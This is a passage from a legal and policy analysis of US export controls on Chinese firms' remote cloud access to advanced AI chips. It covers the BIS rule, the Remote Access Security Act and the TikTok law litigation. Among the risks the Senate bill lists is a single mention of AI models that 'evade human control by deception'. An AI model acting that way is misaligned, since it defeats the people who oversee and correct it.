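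BIS would do better to argue that the end use has changed, which is also how it describes the rule. A judge who had to choose the best reading could decide either way, so the result would depend on how the case reached court. In an ultra vires suit, BIS would probably win, because neither reading is clearly wrong and ECRA contains no specific prohibition. If the government prosecuted a provider for the same conduct, the provider would have a real chance of winning.

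The requirement for data centres that already served Chinese companies before the rule is the hardest to defend, because there may be no transaction for BIS to license. It may also be the hardest to challenge in court, because BIS has only threatened these providers with future restrictions, and courts may refuse to hear a case until the government acts on the threat. Once BIS did act, for example by refusing to license new chips, it could rely on its ordinary power over exports.

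### The weight of the old opinions

BIS's cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 would be a challenger's best evidence of what the law used to mean. In the FedEx case, Millett reasoned that Congress knew in 2018 how BIS interpreted its aiding-and-abetting rule and chose to keep that interpretation. A cloud company could argue that Congress also knew about the cloud opinions and chose to keep them. Along with the regulations, Congress preserved existing "determinations" and "other forms of administrative action" in section 4826, which might include advisory opinions.

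The government would answer that section 4826 keeps those actions in force only until Commerce changes or revokes them. It would add that the opinions were letters about particular companies' situations, whereas the strict-liability rule was a regulation that BIS had enforced in public for decades. It is harder to assume that members of Congress knew about three letters to cloud companies than about a regulation like that.

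*Loper Bright* helps the challenger a little. Roberts wrote that courts should give particular respect to interpretations an agency adopted around the time of the statute and has kept since. BIS's position on cloud services predated ECRA and lasted through most of the statute's first eight years. Its argument that a new tenant can amount to a transfer is much more recent.

Even so, an agency may change its position. In an APA case, BIS would have to acknowledge the change and consider how companies had relied on the old position, but ECRA exempts BIS from that duty. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the new rule as narrowing the earlier position, so the government could also argue that there is no direct conflict to explain. The opinions would therefore do little to stop the rule, but they could be a strong defense for a provider accused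 over a rental that began before it.

### Major questions and national security

A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it grants powers of vast economic or political significance. The challenger would argue that BIS has used a statute about shipments to take control of a large part of the world's cloud-computing business, after telling companies for years that cloud services were outside its rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), one of the main cases on the doctrine, the Supreme Court also considered that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. The unfinished Remote Access Security Act might therefore count for more in this argument than it would under Katsas's reasoning.

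The government would reply that Congress created this system precisely to restrict exports for security reasons. Kavanaugh wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases. Roberts applied it in the tariff case in February 2026, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The rule's known costs are also modest for such cases. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, about 3 percent of the sum at stake in the student-debt case.

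The doctrine has another weakness in an ultra vires suit, where a challenger must show that Congress had clearly forbidden BIS to use the power. The doctrine would show at most that Congress had not clearly given BIS that power. It would be more useful to a defendant in a penalty case, where a judge could ask whether BIS had the power at all.

### Contracts signed before the rule

Suppose a provider in Japan signed a three-year contract in 2025 to rent 2,000 H200s to a Chinese company. The rule gives the provider until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and if BIS refuses, the provider may have to break the contract. The Constitution does not protect it from that, because the clause against impairing contracts applies only to the states, and the Supreme Court has long held that private contracts cannot limit Congress's power to regulate. The provider would have to resolve the matter with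 its customer under the contract's terms.

Fair notice is a separate issue because it concerns whether the government can punish someone. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the FCC had changed its policy on brief indecency after the broadcasts.

The Japanese provider would have a good defence if BIS charged it for conduct before the rule. FedEx lost its fair-notice argument because BIS had twice told it that it was breaking the law. But the provider could cite BIS's cloud opinions and the May 2026 guidance, which let bona fide data-centre operators keep using their chips for now.

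The government's best answer is that BIS gave that assurance only to operators who were otherwise complying with the EAR, and that this provider had bought its chips "for" a Chinese company without the required licence. That argument would be weaker against a provider with many customers. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to assess their enforcement risk, partly because of what BIS wrote in the rule about earlier deployments.

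From 19 November 2026 the provider can no longer claim it had no notice of the rule, because publication in the Federal Register legally counts as notice. It could still argue that parts of the rule are too vague, such as how to count several Chinese customers who are each below the threshold. But courts accept vagueness arguments less readily from businesses than from individuals, partly because a business can ask the agency what a rule means. A provider that noticed the ambiguity and did not ask BIS would have a weak case.

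### Who could sue, and who would want to

To have standing, a plaintiff needs a concrete harm that the rule caused and that a court can fix. Chip sellers and data-centre owners would easily qualify because they need the licences. Their Chinese customers probably would too if they lost computing power. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge a rule for car makers because it predictably reduced fuel sales, and a customer that loses its supplier has a similar complaint. Foreign companies can bring ultra vires claims, as Changji's case shows. A trade association could also sue for its members, but it would normally have to identify at least one member harmed by the rule, so a company could not be sure of staying anonymous.

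Winning an ultra vires case might help only the company that sued. In an APA case a court can set aside a whole rule, but in an ultra vires case it can only order officials not to enforce the rule. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that such orders should generally protect only the plaintiffs. One cloud company would therefore pay for the lawsuit while the rule stayed in force for its competitors, unless they joined the case or filed their own.

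Suing could also hurt a provider's business, because it would be suing the officials who decide its licence applications. The suit would require it to disclose how much computing power it rents to Chinese companies, which could draw attention to old shipments that BIS regards as violations. The case might also outlast the contract it was meant to save. FedEx waited three years for its appeals ruling, and after a similar wait a data centre's chips would be several years old.

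The two companies that sued in 2019 and 2021 had less to fear from BIS than most cloud providers do. FedEx mainly ships other people's goods and needs few licences of its own, and Changji was already on the Entity List. A cloud company that wants more Nvidia chips every year has more to fear. Aolani, for example, would gain little from a court order blocking § 744.24, because it would still need a licence to bring its new chips into Malaysia.

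## The Remote Access Security Act

A cloud company challenging the November 2026 rule could rely heavily on the fact that ECRA does not mention remote use. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would largely remove that argument by adding remote access to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that the Commerce Department may already control under ECRA. The House of Representatives has passed versions of the bill in two successive Congresses, but the Senate has passed neither.

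### Two House votes and a Senate committee

Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the first version, H.R. 8152. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) on 9 September 2024, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025 because the Senate had not acted on it.

Lawler tried again on 7 April 2025, introducing H.R. 2683 with five cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it two days later by 51 to 0, according to the legislative tracking site Open States. The full House took it up nine months later, on 12 January 2026, under a procedure meant for bills with wide support, which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill passed by 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

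Republican senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill there in August 2026, and neither bill appears to have moved since. In the ten months after the House vote, BIS finished its own rule and put it into force.

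### The annual defence bill

Bills that cannot get their own Senate vote often become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) notes that ECRA became law this way in 2018.

RASA's supporters tried the same route. On 17 June 2026 a coalition asked Congress to put RASA and three other export-control measures into the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Lawler also proposed adding RASA to the House's defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

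The other three measures did better. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after export, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report reposted by Senator Banks's office, included those three in the Senate's package and did not mention RASA. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

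House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a combined text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It also includes a water-projects act and a forestry act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text contains the three chip acts and was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Techkoll does not mention RASA as part of the text.

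The package may still serve some of RASA's purpose. The original Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* would have required a licence to export chips to countries of concern. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Act now also targets Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language that McCormick backed. This is a single news report, and it does not specify whether the language restricts rentals directly or leaves that to BIS. If the language covers only overseas data centres, it is narrower than RASA, which also covers chips in the United States.

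Any version of RASA that has not become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 expires. The quickest remaining route for the bill itself would be for the Senate to pass H.R. 2683 unchanged, which would send it to the President. If the Senate amended it or passed S. 3519 instead, the House would have to vote again, with little time left.

### How the two bills define remote access

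Both bills define remote access in ECRA and add it to the statute's provisions on policy, licensing, penalties and enforcement. Their definitions differ in almost every element.

Under the House-passed *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access has four elements:

- A foreign person gains access to any item subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA.
- The person does so through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service.
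- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Commerce Secretary has determined that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The 2024 version was limited to items on the Commerce Control List and gave examples of dangerous uses. The House dropped both the limit and the examples, so the current bill also covers items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, including most ordinary consumer goods.

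The House definition counts only access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This may not protect providers much from the strict liability that FedEx faced when it unknowingly delivered parcels to listed companies, because the words most naturally describe the foreign person's access. A Chinese company that rents chips under a false identity does so on purpose, however carefully the provider checked that identity. The provider would have to persuade BIS or a court that the words also apply to its own conduct.

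The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) applies only when a "foreign person of concern" accesses an item on the Commerce Control List from outside the United States. That term covers the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, companies located or headquartered in those countries, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. It also covers persons "subject to the jurisdiction of" those governments, which could include a Chinese citizen living in London. The customer must also use a cloud infrastructure service, which the bill defines as infrastructure as a service, as defined by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

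The Senate bill sets a stricter test for risk, under which the Secretary must determine that using the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" through the use of software. Its examples include training an AI model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automates cyberattacks against many targets, or evades human control by deception. They also include surveillance designed to undermine human rights.

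The same evidence could lead to different results under the two tests. In May 2025 BIS determined that giving Chinese companies access to chips for AI training "has the potential to enable" military and weapons uses. That finding would easily meet the House test. Under the Senate test, a provider could argue that a potential use has not been demonstrated. BIS might respond that the test concerns the type of item, so one proven misuse of an H200 anywhere would justify controlling remote use of H200s generally. The bill's wording supports either reading.

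The Senate bill would also end BIS's authority over remote access ten years after enactment, while the House bill has no end date. Both require the Secretary to keep Congress informed of planned regulations, including the risk they address and their effect on the American economy. The Senate bill adds their effect on the cloud industry's competitiveness and requires a public report within a year, with recommendations on privacy, compliance costs and faster licensing. The House bill specifies that BIS does not need the committees' approval. Because the duty to inform Congress applies to regulations in both bills, BIS could apparently send an "is informed" letter to a single company without briefing Congress first.

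### Which services each version reaches

NIST divides cloud services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer controls the most and installs even the operating system. With platform as a service, the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies its own programs or data. With software as a service, the customer uses the provider's finished application.

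A Beijing AI developer could rent servers with H200 chips in Virginia and use its own software to train a chatbot on them. Either bill would let BIS require a licence for this once the Secretary made the necessary finding.

The developer could instead upload its data to a managed training platform, where the provider's software assigns the work to the same chips. The developer would get much the same model, but the Senate bill probably wouldn't cover the service. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the legislation, considers this the Senate bill's main flaw. Its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* proposes adding platform services to the definition, along with any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. Without such a change, a provider could try to avoid a licence requirement by adding a layer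 of management software to its rentals.

If the developer gave up on training and sent questions to an American company's finished model, it would be using software as a service. IAPS reads the House definition as broad enough to cover this. The government would not have to show that the model is controlled technology, because each question also uses a chip, and the House bill does not limit how a customer gets access to the chip.

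| Customer and service | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing company rents H200s and runs its own software | Covered | Covered |
| Beijing company uses a managed training platform | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Beijing company sends questions to an American AI model | Apparently covered | Not covered |
| Beijing company uses chip-design software on the vendor's server | Covered | Not covered |
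| German company with no Chinese parent rents H200s | Covered | Not covered |

"Covered" here means only that BIS could decide to require a licence.

As the German example shows, the House bill would let BIS require licences from cloud customers in any country, much as the AI Diffusion Rule required them for chip exports to any country. The Senate bill would not allow that, and its list of countries omits several that § 744.24 of the EAR covers, such as Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, which are in Country Group D:5.

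Both bills leave a gap for Chinese companies' American offices. ECRA generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as American, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Delaware would not be a foreign person under the House bill, though BIS could still restrict remote access by the subsidiary's colleagues in Beijing. The Senate bill counts the subsidiary as a foreign person of concern because of its parent, but covers only access from outside the United States, so the subsidiary's staff could work from California without a licence. Under either bill, they would still need to get the finished model to China, and BIS might be able to control that transfer as an export.

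### Authority without a control

Neither version would stop any rentals immediately. The House bill only gives the Commerce Department the power to require an export licence for remote access, though Bloomberg Government's summary describes it as prohibiting foreign entities from obtaining access without one. The Secretary would first have to find a serious risk, and BIS would have to decide which items, customers and quantities need a licence. Neither bill sets a deadline for these steps.

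BIS could act quickly under either bill. Neither amends section 4821 of ECRA, which exempts export-control functions from notice and comment, so BIS could issue the new control as an interim final rule and enforce it within days. It could also reuse much of its November work, including the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP and the exemption for recommender systems. But Commerce's 18-month delay in replacing the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that a lack of clear authority was not the only obstacle.

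Neither bill requires American providers to implement "know-your-customer controls", or identity checks, although the coalition that FDD Action organised describes RASA as doing so in its summary. BIS could impose such a requirement by rule or as a licence condition. Providers would also need to know who their customers were to comply with any licence requirement based on a customer's nationality or headquarters.

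### What BIS could do under the new authority

RASA's clearest gain would be authority over chips in the United States, which § 744.24 does not cover. BIS can require a licence for a large cluster in Malaysia that serves ByteDance, but not for the same cluster in Virginia. This is odd, because the government can inspect a data centre and punish its owner far more easily in the United States than abroad. RASA would let BIS apply the same threshold in both places.

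RASA would also help with chips already abroad. BIS could require a license for a Chinese customer's continuing access, without having to show that an in-country transfer had taken place. Aolani, ByteDance's provider in Malaysia, could then need permission for its existing H100 servers as well as for new ones. BIS would still have no inspectors with a right to enter the building, so it would probably keep relying on Aolani's need for more American chips.

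The House bill covers software as well as hardware. It would let BIS require a licence for remote use of controlled encryption software, which BIS's 2014 advisory opinion had placed outside the definition of an export. BIS could also require a licence for remote use of chip-design software, which some foreign companies cannot lawfully download.

The largest question is how the act would apply to AI models. In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted access to two models over the internet, and lawyers doubted that ECRA allowed this. IAPS writes that a law covering software as a service "would in effect grant BIS authority to impose model access controls". It sees an opportunity for Congress to set the limits of such controls itself, so that officials don't have to stretch powers meant for other purposes.

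The House bill contains few limits of that kind, but it does preserve some protection for information. Section 4813(b) of ECRA bars BIS from controlling exports that IEEPA's exceptions protect, unless the President makes certain findings, and both bills would extend this bar to remote access. The exceptions would probably not help a company wanting to rent a chip, but users of a finished chatbot might argue that its answers are informational materials, as TikTok users did about videos. A letter like the one to Anthropic would have a firmer basis only if it relied on the new authority and the Secretary had made the required finding.

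### Reversal and lawsuits

RASA would make BIS's authority durable, but not any particular restriction. A later administration could leave the authority unused, suspend a rule issued under it as quickly as BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, or announce that it would not enforce the rule, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule. To prevent this, Congress would have to write the restriction into the statute. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act takes that approach to sales, barring American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

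The authority itself would be much harder to take away. A court could not overturn it by deciding that a rental is not a transfer, and only another act of Congress could repeal it. But under the Senate bill, it would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. ECRA's other control powers do not expire, so a cloud company could expect the stricter treatment of rentals to lapse while the controls on shipping chips continued.

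RASA would help the government most where the present rule is weakest, which is against a provider accused of renting out chips in an existing data centre without a licence. The provider could no longer argue that ECRA covers only movements of items and changes of use. The major questions doctrine would also give it little help, because Congress would have expressly given BIS the disputed power. Companies still could not sue under the APA over a poorly reasoned rule, because the exemption in section 4821 would also cover the new functions, but they could still bring constitutional claims.

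The Senate bill's requirement that an item's use "has demonstrated" a serious risk would give challengers a new argument. The FedEx and Esquel cases failed because the judges found no clear statutory limit that BIS had crossed, and this requirement might be such a limit. If the Secretary cited only possible future harm, a provider would have a better claim than either of those companies had. Courts would still hesitate to question the evidence for a national security finding, so the claim would be strongest if the Secretary offered no evidence of past harm.

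A narrow law could even weaken the November rule. Suppose Congress enacted the Senate bill, and BIS then used § 744.24 to refuse a licence for chips bound for a data centre that serves a Venezuelan company. The data centre's owner could argue that Congress had considered whose remote access to restrict and had left Venezuela out. BIS would answer that § 744.24 controls shipments, under powers that the new law did not change. BIS probably has the better argument for new chips, but its argument would be weaker for chips already in place, where its control is hard to distinguish from a control on remote access. Neither bill states that it preserves existing powers over data centres, and adding a sentence that does so would resolve much of this dispute.

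Either version of RASA might help providers defend past rentals. Courts usually presume that Congress amends a statute to change the law, so a provider charged over a 2025 rental could cite RASA as evidence that ECRA did not previously cover remote access. The government could reply that Congress was only removing doubt, as it sometimes does, so the argument would support the provider's defence without deciding the case.

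### The arguments for the bill

Supporters describe RASA as closing a loophole. FDD Action's endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), calls the gap "dangerous" because foreign adversaries can use the internet to reach technology that they "are barred from acquiring physically". The announcement from Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), makes the more legal argument that ECRA lets the government regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers but does not explicitly address remote access.

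IAPS estimates that if Chinese companies rent computing power equal to 670,000 H100 chips, as reports suggest, their total access to advanced AI computing would be about 60 percent higher than without the rentals. That implies they have the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s from other sources. The estimate is rough because cloud companies do not publish customer lists. Much of the rented capacity may also be in data centres that the November rule now covers.

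Supporters disagree on how far the law should go. The House sponsors wrote a broad power and left the details to BIS. IAPS would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List but include platform services. It warns that too broad a law "risks handing the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services". Even the Senate's limit is loose, because the list includes many ordinary computers and encryption products along with AI chips.

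### The arguments against it

Much of the recent public opposition has been to the wider set of chip measures rather than to RASA in particular. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued in November that leaving these measures out of the defence bill would protect American technology companies. He sees the measures as a danger to the AI chip industry. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House backing, to keep an earlier chip measure out of the defence bill.

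Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that China should be able to get earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, Techkoll reports. That reasoning applies even better to renting chips than to selling them, because a provider can cut off a tenant within hours but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. On this view, if a licence requirement drove Chinese developers to Huawei's chips, the United States would lose revenue, information about what they are building, and a means of pressure. The argument depends on the government being willing to cut tenants off before they finish training a model, because they can keep the model afterwards.

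Cloud companies also worry about losing foreign customers. When Commerce consulted them about customer identification in 2021, some warned that these customers would move to providers based abroad. A control on remote access could have the same effect if it applied in practice only to American companies. RASA lessens this problem in principle, because American-designed chips remain subject to US jurisdiction wherever they are, so a Malaysian provider would need the same licence. But BIS can enforce the rule much more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia. The House bill would also let BIS restrict customers in friendly countries, which might lead a German company to avoid American chips even if BIS never used the power.

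Since November, opponents can also argue that the bill is no longer needed. BIS has restricted the largest overseas rentals to Chinese companies without new legislation, and it would probably win a lawsuit over chips not yet shipped. Nvidia also began limiting its partners' Chinese business before the rule came out. Congress could wait to see how the rule works before giving BIS a power that also covers hosted software and finished AI models.

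This is a good argument against rushing the House version, but it does not make the bill redundant. The November rule leaves out chips in the United States and has a weaker legal basis for chips already installed abroad. A bill limited to those two gaps would be much narrower than H.R. 2683. It would resemble the Senate version, but it would also cover platform services, define risk less ambiguously and preserve BIS's existing powers.

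### The Cloud Security Act

Another bill in Congress, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), would rely on cloud companies to report suspicious customers. John Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on 26 June 2026 and introduced it on 30 June as H.R. 9546. The release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), describes the same workaround that RASA addresses and emphasizes renting through "an American cloud computing provider".

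The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) presents the bill as "giving providers the tools they need to flag suspicious behavior and report misuse", which suggests that reporting would be voluntary. In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, Moolenaar uses stronger language, saying the bill "will require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying who their users are. The two descriptions are compatible if identity checks are compulsory and reports are not, but the sponsors' statements don't make clear which duties are compulsory.

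Voluntary reporting can also require legislation. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without a legal order, the customer's consent or another exception. If a new company in Singapore asked an American provider for 5,000 H200s, paid through an account in Hong Kong and logged in mostly from Beijing, the provider could refuse the business but might hesitate to tell the Commerce Department why. A law that protected good-faith reports would remove the legal risk, and officials could then look for the same customer at other providers.

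As its sponsors describe it, the bill would be lighter than RASA because it focuses on identifying and reporting customers and would not create a licensing system for rentals. It is closer to the customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 and never finished. That rule would have required reports on large training runs, whereas a voluntary system would depend on providers' willingness to report paying customers. Some would do so to protect their reputation or their supply of chips. But a provider that earns much of its revenue from one Chinese customer has little reason to report it, and a foreign-owned company such as Aolani might not be covered.

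## A technology statute in court: the TikTok divestiture law

If Congress passed RASA, opponents could challenge the statute itself only on constitutional grounds, because the APA applies to agencies, not Congress. ByteDance faced the same limit when it challenged a 2024 law requiring it to sell TikTok's American business, and it lost in both courts that heard the case.

The 2020 orders against TikTok had failed largely because IEEPA protects exchanges of information. Congress wrote no such exception into the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which it passed as part of *Public Law 118-50* (2024). The act made it unlawful to distribute TikTok through an app store in the United States, or to supply it with "internet hosting services" for American users, unless ByteDance sold the app. The President could add other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran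 or North Korea after a public notice and a report to Congress. Violators could owe up to $5,000 for each American user affected, or $850 billion for an app with 170 million users.

Congress defined hosting to include "cloud hosting" and other computing resources for websites and online services, so it had already barred American cloud companies from renting computers to ByteDance to help TikTok reach American users. ByteDance could still have rented chips in Virginia for other purposes, such as training an unrelated AI model.

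### From enactment to the Supreme Court in 268 days

The House passed its version by 352 to 65 on 13 March 2024, eight days after sponsors introduced it. The Senate approved a revised version by 79 to 18 on 23 April, as part of a foreign aid package.

| Event | Date | Days after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden signs the law | 24 April 2024 | 0 |
| TikTok and ByteDance sue | 7 May 2024 | 13 |
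| D.C. Circuit hears the case | 16 September 2024 | 145 |
| Last day to challenge the law | 6 October 2024 | 165 |
| D.C. Circuit upholds the law | 6 December 2024 | 226 |
| Supreme Court takes the case | 18 December 2024 | 238 |
| Supreme Court hears the case | 10 January 2025 | 261 |
| Supreme Court upholds the law | 17 January 2025 | 268 |
| Ban takes effect | 19 January 2025 | 270 |

Congress made this speed possible by requiring every challenge to start in the D.C. Circuit. Challengers had 165 days to contest the law itself and 90 days to contest any later decision made under it. Trial judges in three cities had blocked the 2020 app bans, but challengers to the 2024 law could not go to a trial judge. The parties filed sworn statements with their briefs, and the D.C. Circuit found no dispute over essential facts that would prevent a decision. No court suspended the law during the case.

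In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered only the parts of the law that named TikTok and ByteDance. The President had not used his power to add other apps, so the judges thought it "self-evidently premature" to consider blocking him from doing so. A court would probably also find a cloud company's challenge to RASA premature if BIS had not yet written any control under it.

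### Free speech and the level of scrutiny

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued mainly that the law violated the First Amendment. The test a court applies to such a claim depends on the kind of law. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that target speech for its content, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

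The government defended the law by arguing that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans and to secretly manipulate what they saw. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law on both grounds. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but thought intermediate scrutiny was enough, partly because the United States has restricted foreign control of broadcasting since the first radio laws.

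The U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the law, without dissent, in its own *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It doubted that a rule about who owns a company directly regulates speech, but assumed that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data collection is unrelated to what people say on the app. That standard did not require the government to choose the least restrictive measure available, so TikTok could not defeat the law by proposing alternatives such as limits on data sharing.

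TikTok argued that the other reason, manipulation, was about content and tainted the whole law. The Court answered that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's manipulation argument. He wrote, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'." He seriously doubted that the law was neutral about content but thought it would survive anyway.

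The justices had about two weeks to decide the case after the last briefs came in. They stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

### What Congress had to show

TikTok accused Congress of ignoring alternatives to a ban, as it had accused Commerce in 2020. It said Congress had never considered the security agreement it had negotiated over in 2021 and 2022, under which Oracle would store American users' data and inspect the app's code. The D.C. Circuit replied that Congress "is not obligated, when enacting its statutes, to make a record" of the kind agencies make. It added that Congress knew about the proposal because officials had briefed congressional committees during the negotiations.

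The record still helped the government. In answering the argument about mixed motives, the Supreme Court relied on *House Report 118-417*, the committee report on the House bill, which dealt overwhelmingly with data collection. Both courts said they had not relied on the classified evidence the government filed. A committee writing a cloud statute could therefore document publicly how rented chips might assist cyberattacks or weapons development. If its report focused instead on Chinese chatbots spreading propaganda, challengers would have an argument for strict scrutiny.

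### Punishment, equal protection and property

The Supreme Court told the parties to focus on free speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, so the D.C. Circuit's rulings on the other claims stand.

TikTok argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The law plainly singled TikTok out, so the question was whether it imposed punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered whether the burden resembled historical punishments, whether it served some other purpose, and whether legislators had meant to punish. It concluded that the law was not a punishment and compared it to ordinary limits on the lines of business a company may enter. ByteDance could escape the ban at any time by selling TikTok, and the law aimed to prevent future harm. The court did not decide whether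 this prohibition on bills of attainder protects corporations at all.

The equal protection claim failed because the government had identified risks specific to TikTok. The judges also noted that TikTok had received more process than a company the President might add later, because officials had negotiated with TikTok for years.

TikTok also argued that the law took its property without compensation. A regulation automatically counts as a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. ByteDance could sell the user base, the brand and much of the code, even if China refused to let it export the recommendation algorithm. The court would not let China create a constitutional claim against an American law by blocking the sale.

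These claims would be even weaker against the cloud measures. Neither RASA nor BIS's November 2026 rule names a company, and the bill of attainder clause limits legislatures, not agencies. A data-centre owner who lost a Chinese tenant could still rent the chips to someone else.

### A valid law that went unenforced

TikTok became unavailable to American users after the ruling but soon came back, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). On 20 January 2025, the day after the ban took effect, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump granted five extensions, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026). The trade publication Net Influencer reports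 that a later lawsuit alleges he never made the certifications.

Congress wrote that the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall" pursue enforcement against any she found. Attorney General Pam Bondi instead wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law by supporting TikTok, and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them. Her assurance was stronger than Commerce's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A later administration might still dispute whether an Attorney General can forgive violations that have not yet happened.

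The law still had some effect. The D.C. Circuit had predicted that the risk of penalties alone might lead other companies to drop TikTok, and Apple and Google kept it out of their American app stores until mid-February 2025.

ByteDance closed a deal on 22 January 2026, one day before the last enforcement pause ended, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. By then the ban had formally been in effect for 368 days. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX each took 15 percent of the new American company. TechInformed reported before the closing that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold 30.1 percent and ByteDance 19.9 percent. Under the law, a foreign-adversary stake of 20 percent would have counted as control.

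The law also required the President to determine that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta say the deal fails that test. They sued in the D.C. Circuit on 5 March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026), which lists the case as ongoing. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* reports that they also asked the court to declare the extensions unlawful.

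In May the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors had sued too late and lacked standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). The filing deadline, which had helped the government defend the law, may now block a challenge to its failure to enforce it. The investors sued 161 days after Trump approved the outline of the deal in an executive order on 25 September 2025, but only 42 days after the deal closed. They missed the 90-day limit if it ran from the order, but met it if it ran from the closing.

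Standing may be the harder obstacle. The investors must show that the government's failure to enforce the law against TikTok hurt them personally, presumably by helping a competitor of companies whose shares they own. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the government arrest more immigrants, and said that people generally have no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else.

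The TikTok law went unenforced for a year even though it named its target, set a date and directed the Attorney General to act. RASA does none of these three things, so supporters of a cloud statute have reason to worry that it could also go unenforced.

### Encryption code as speech

Companies have also used the First Amendment to challenge export controls. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting code on the internet counted as exporting it.

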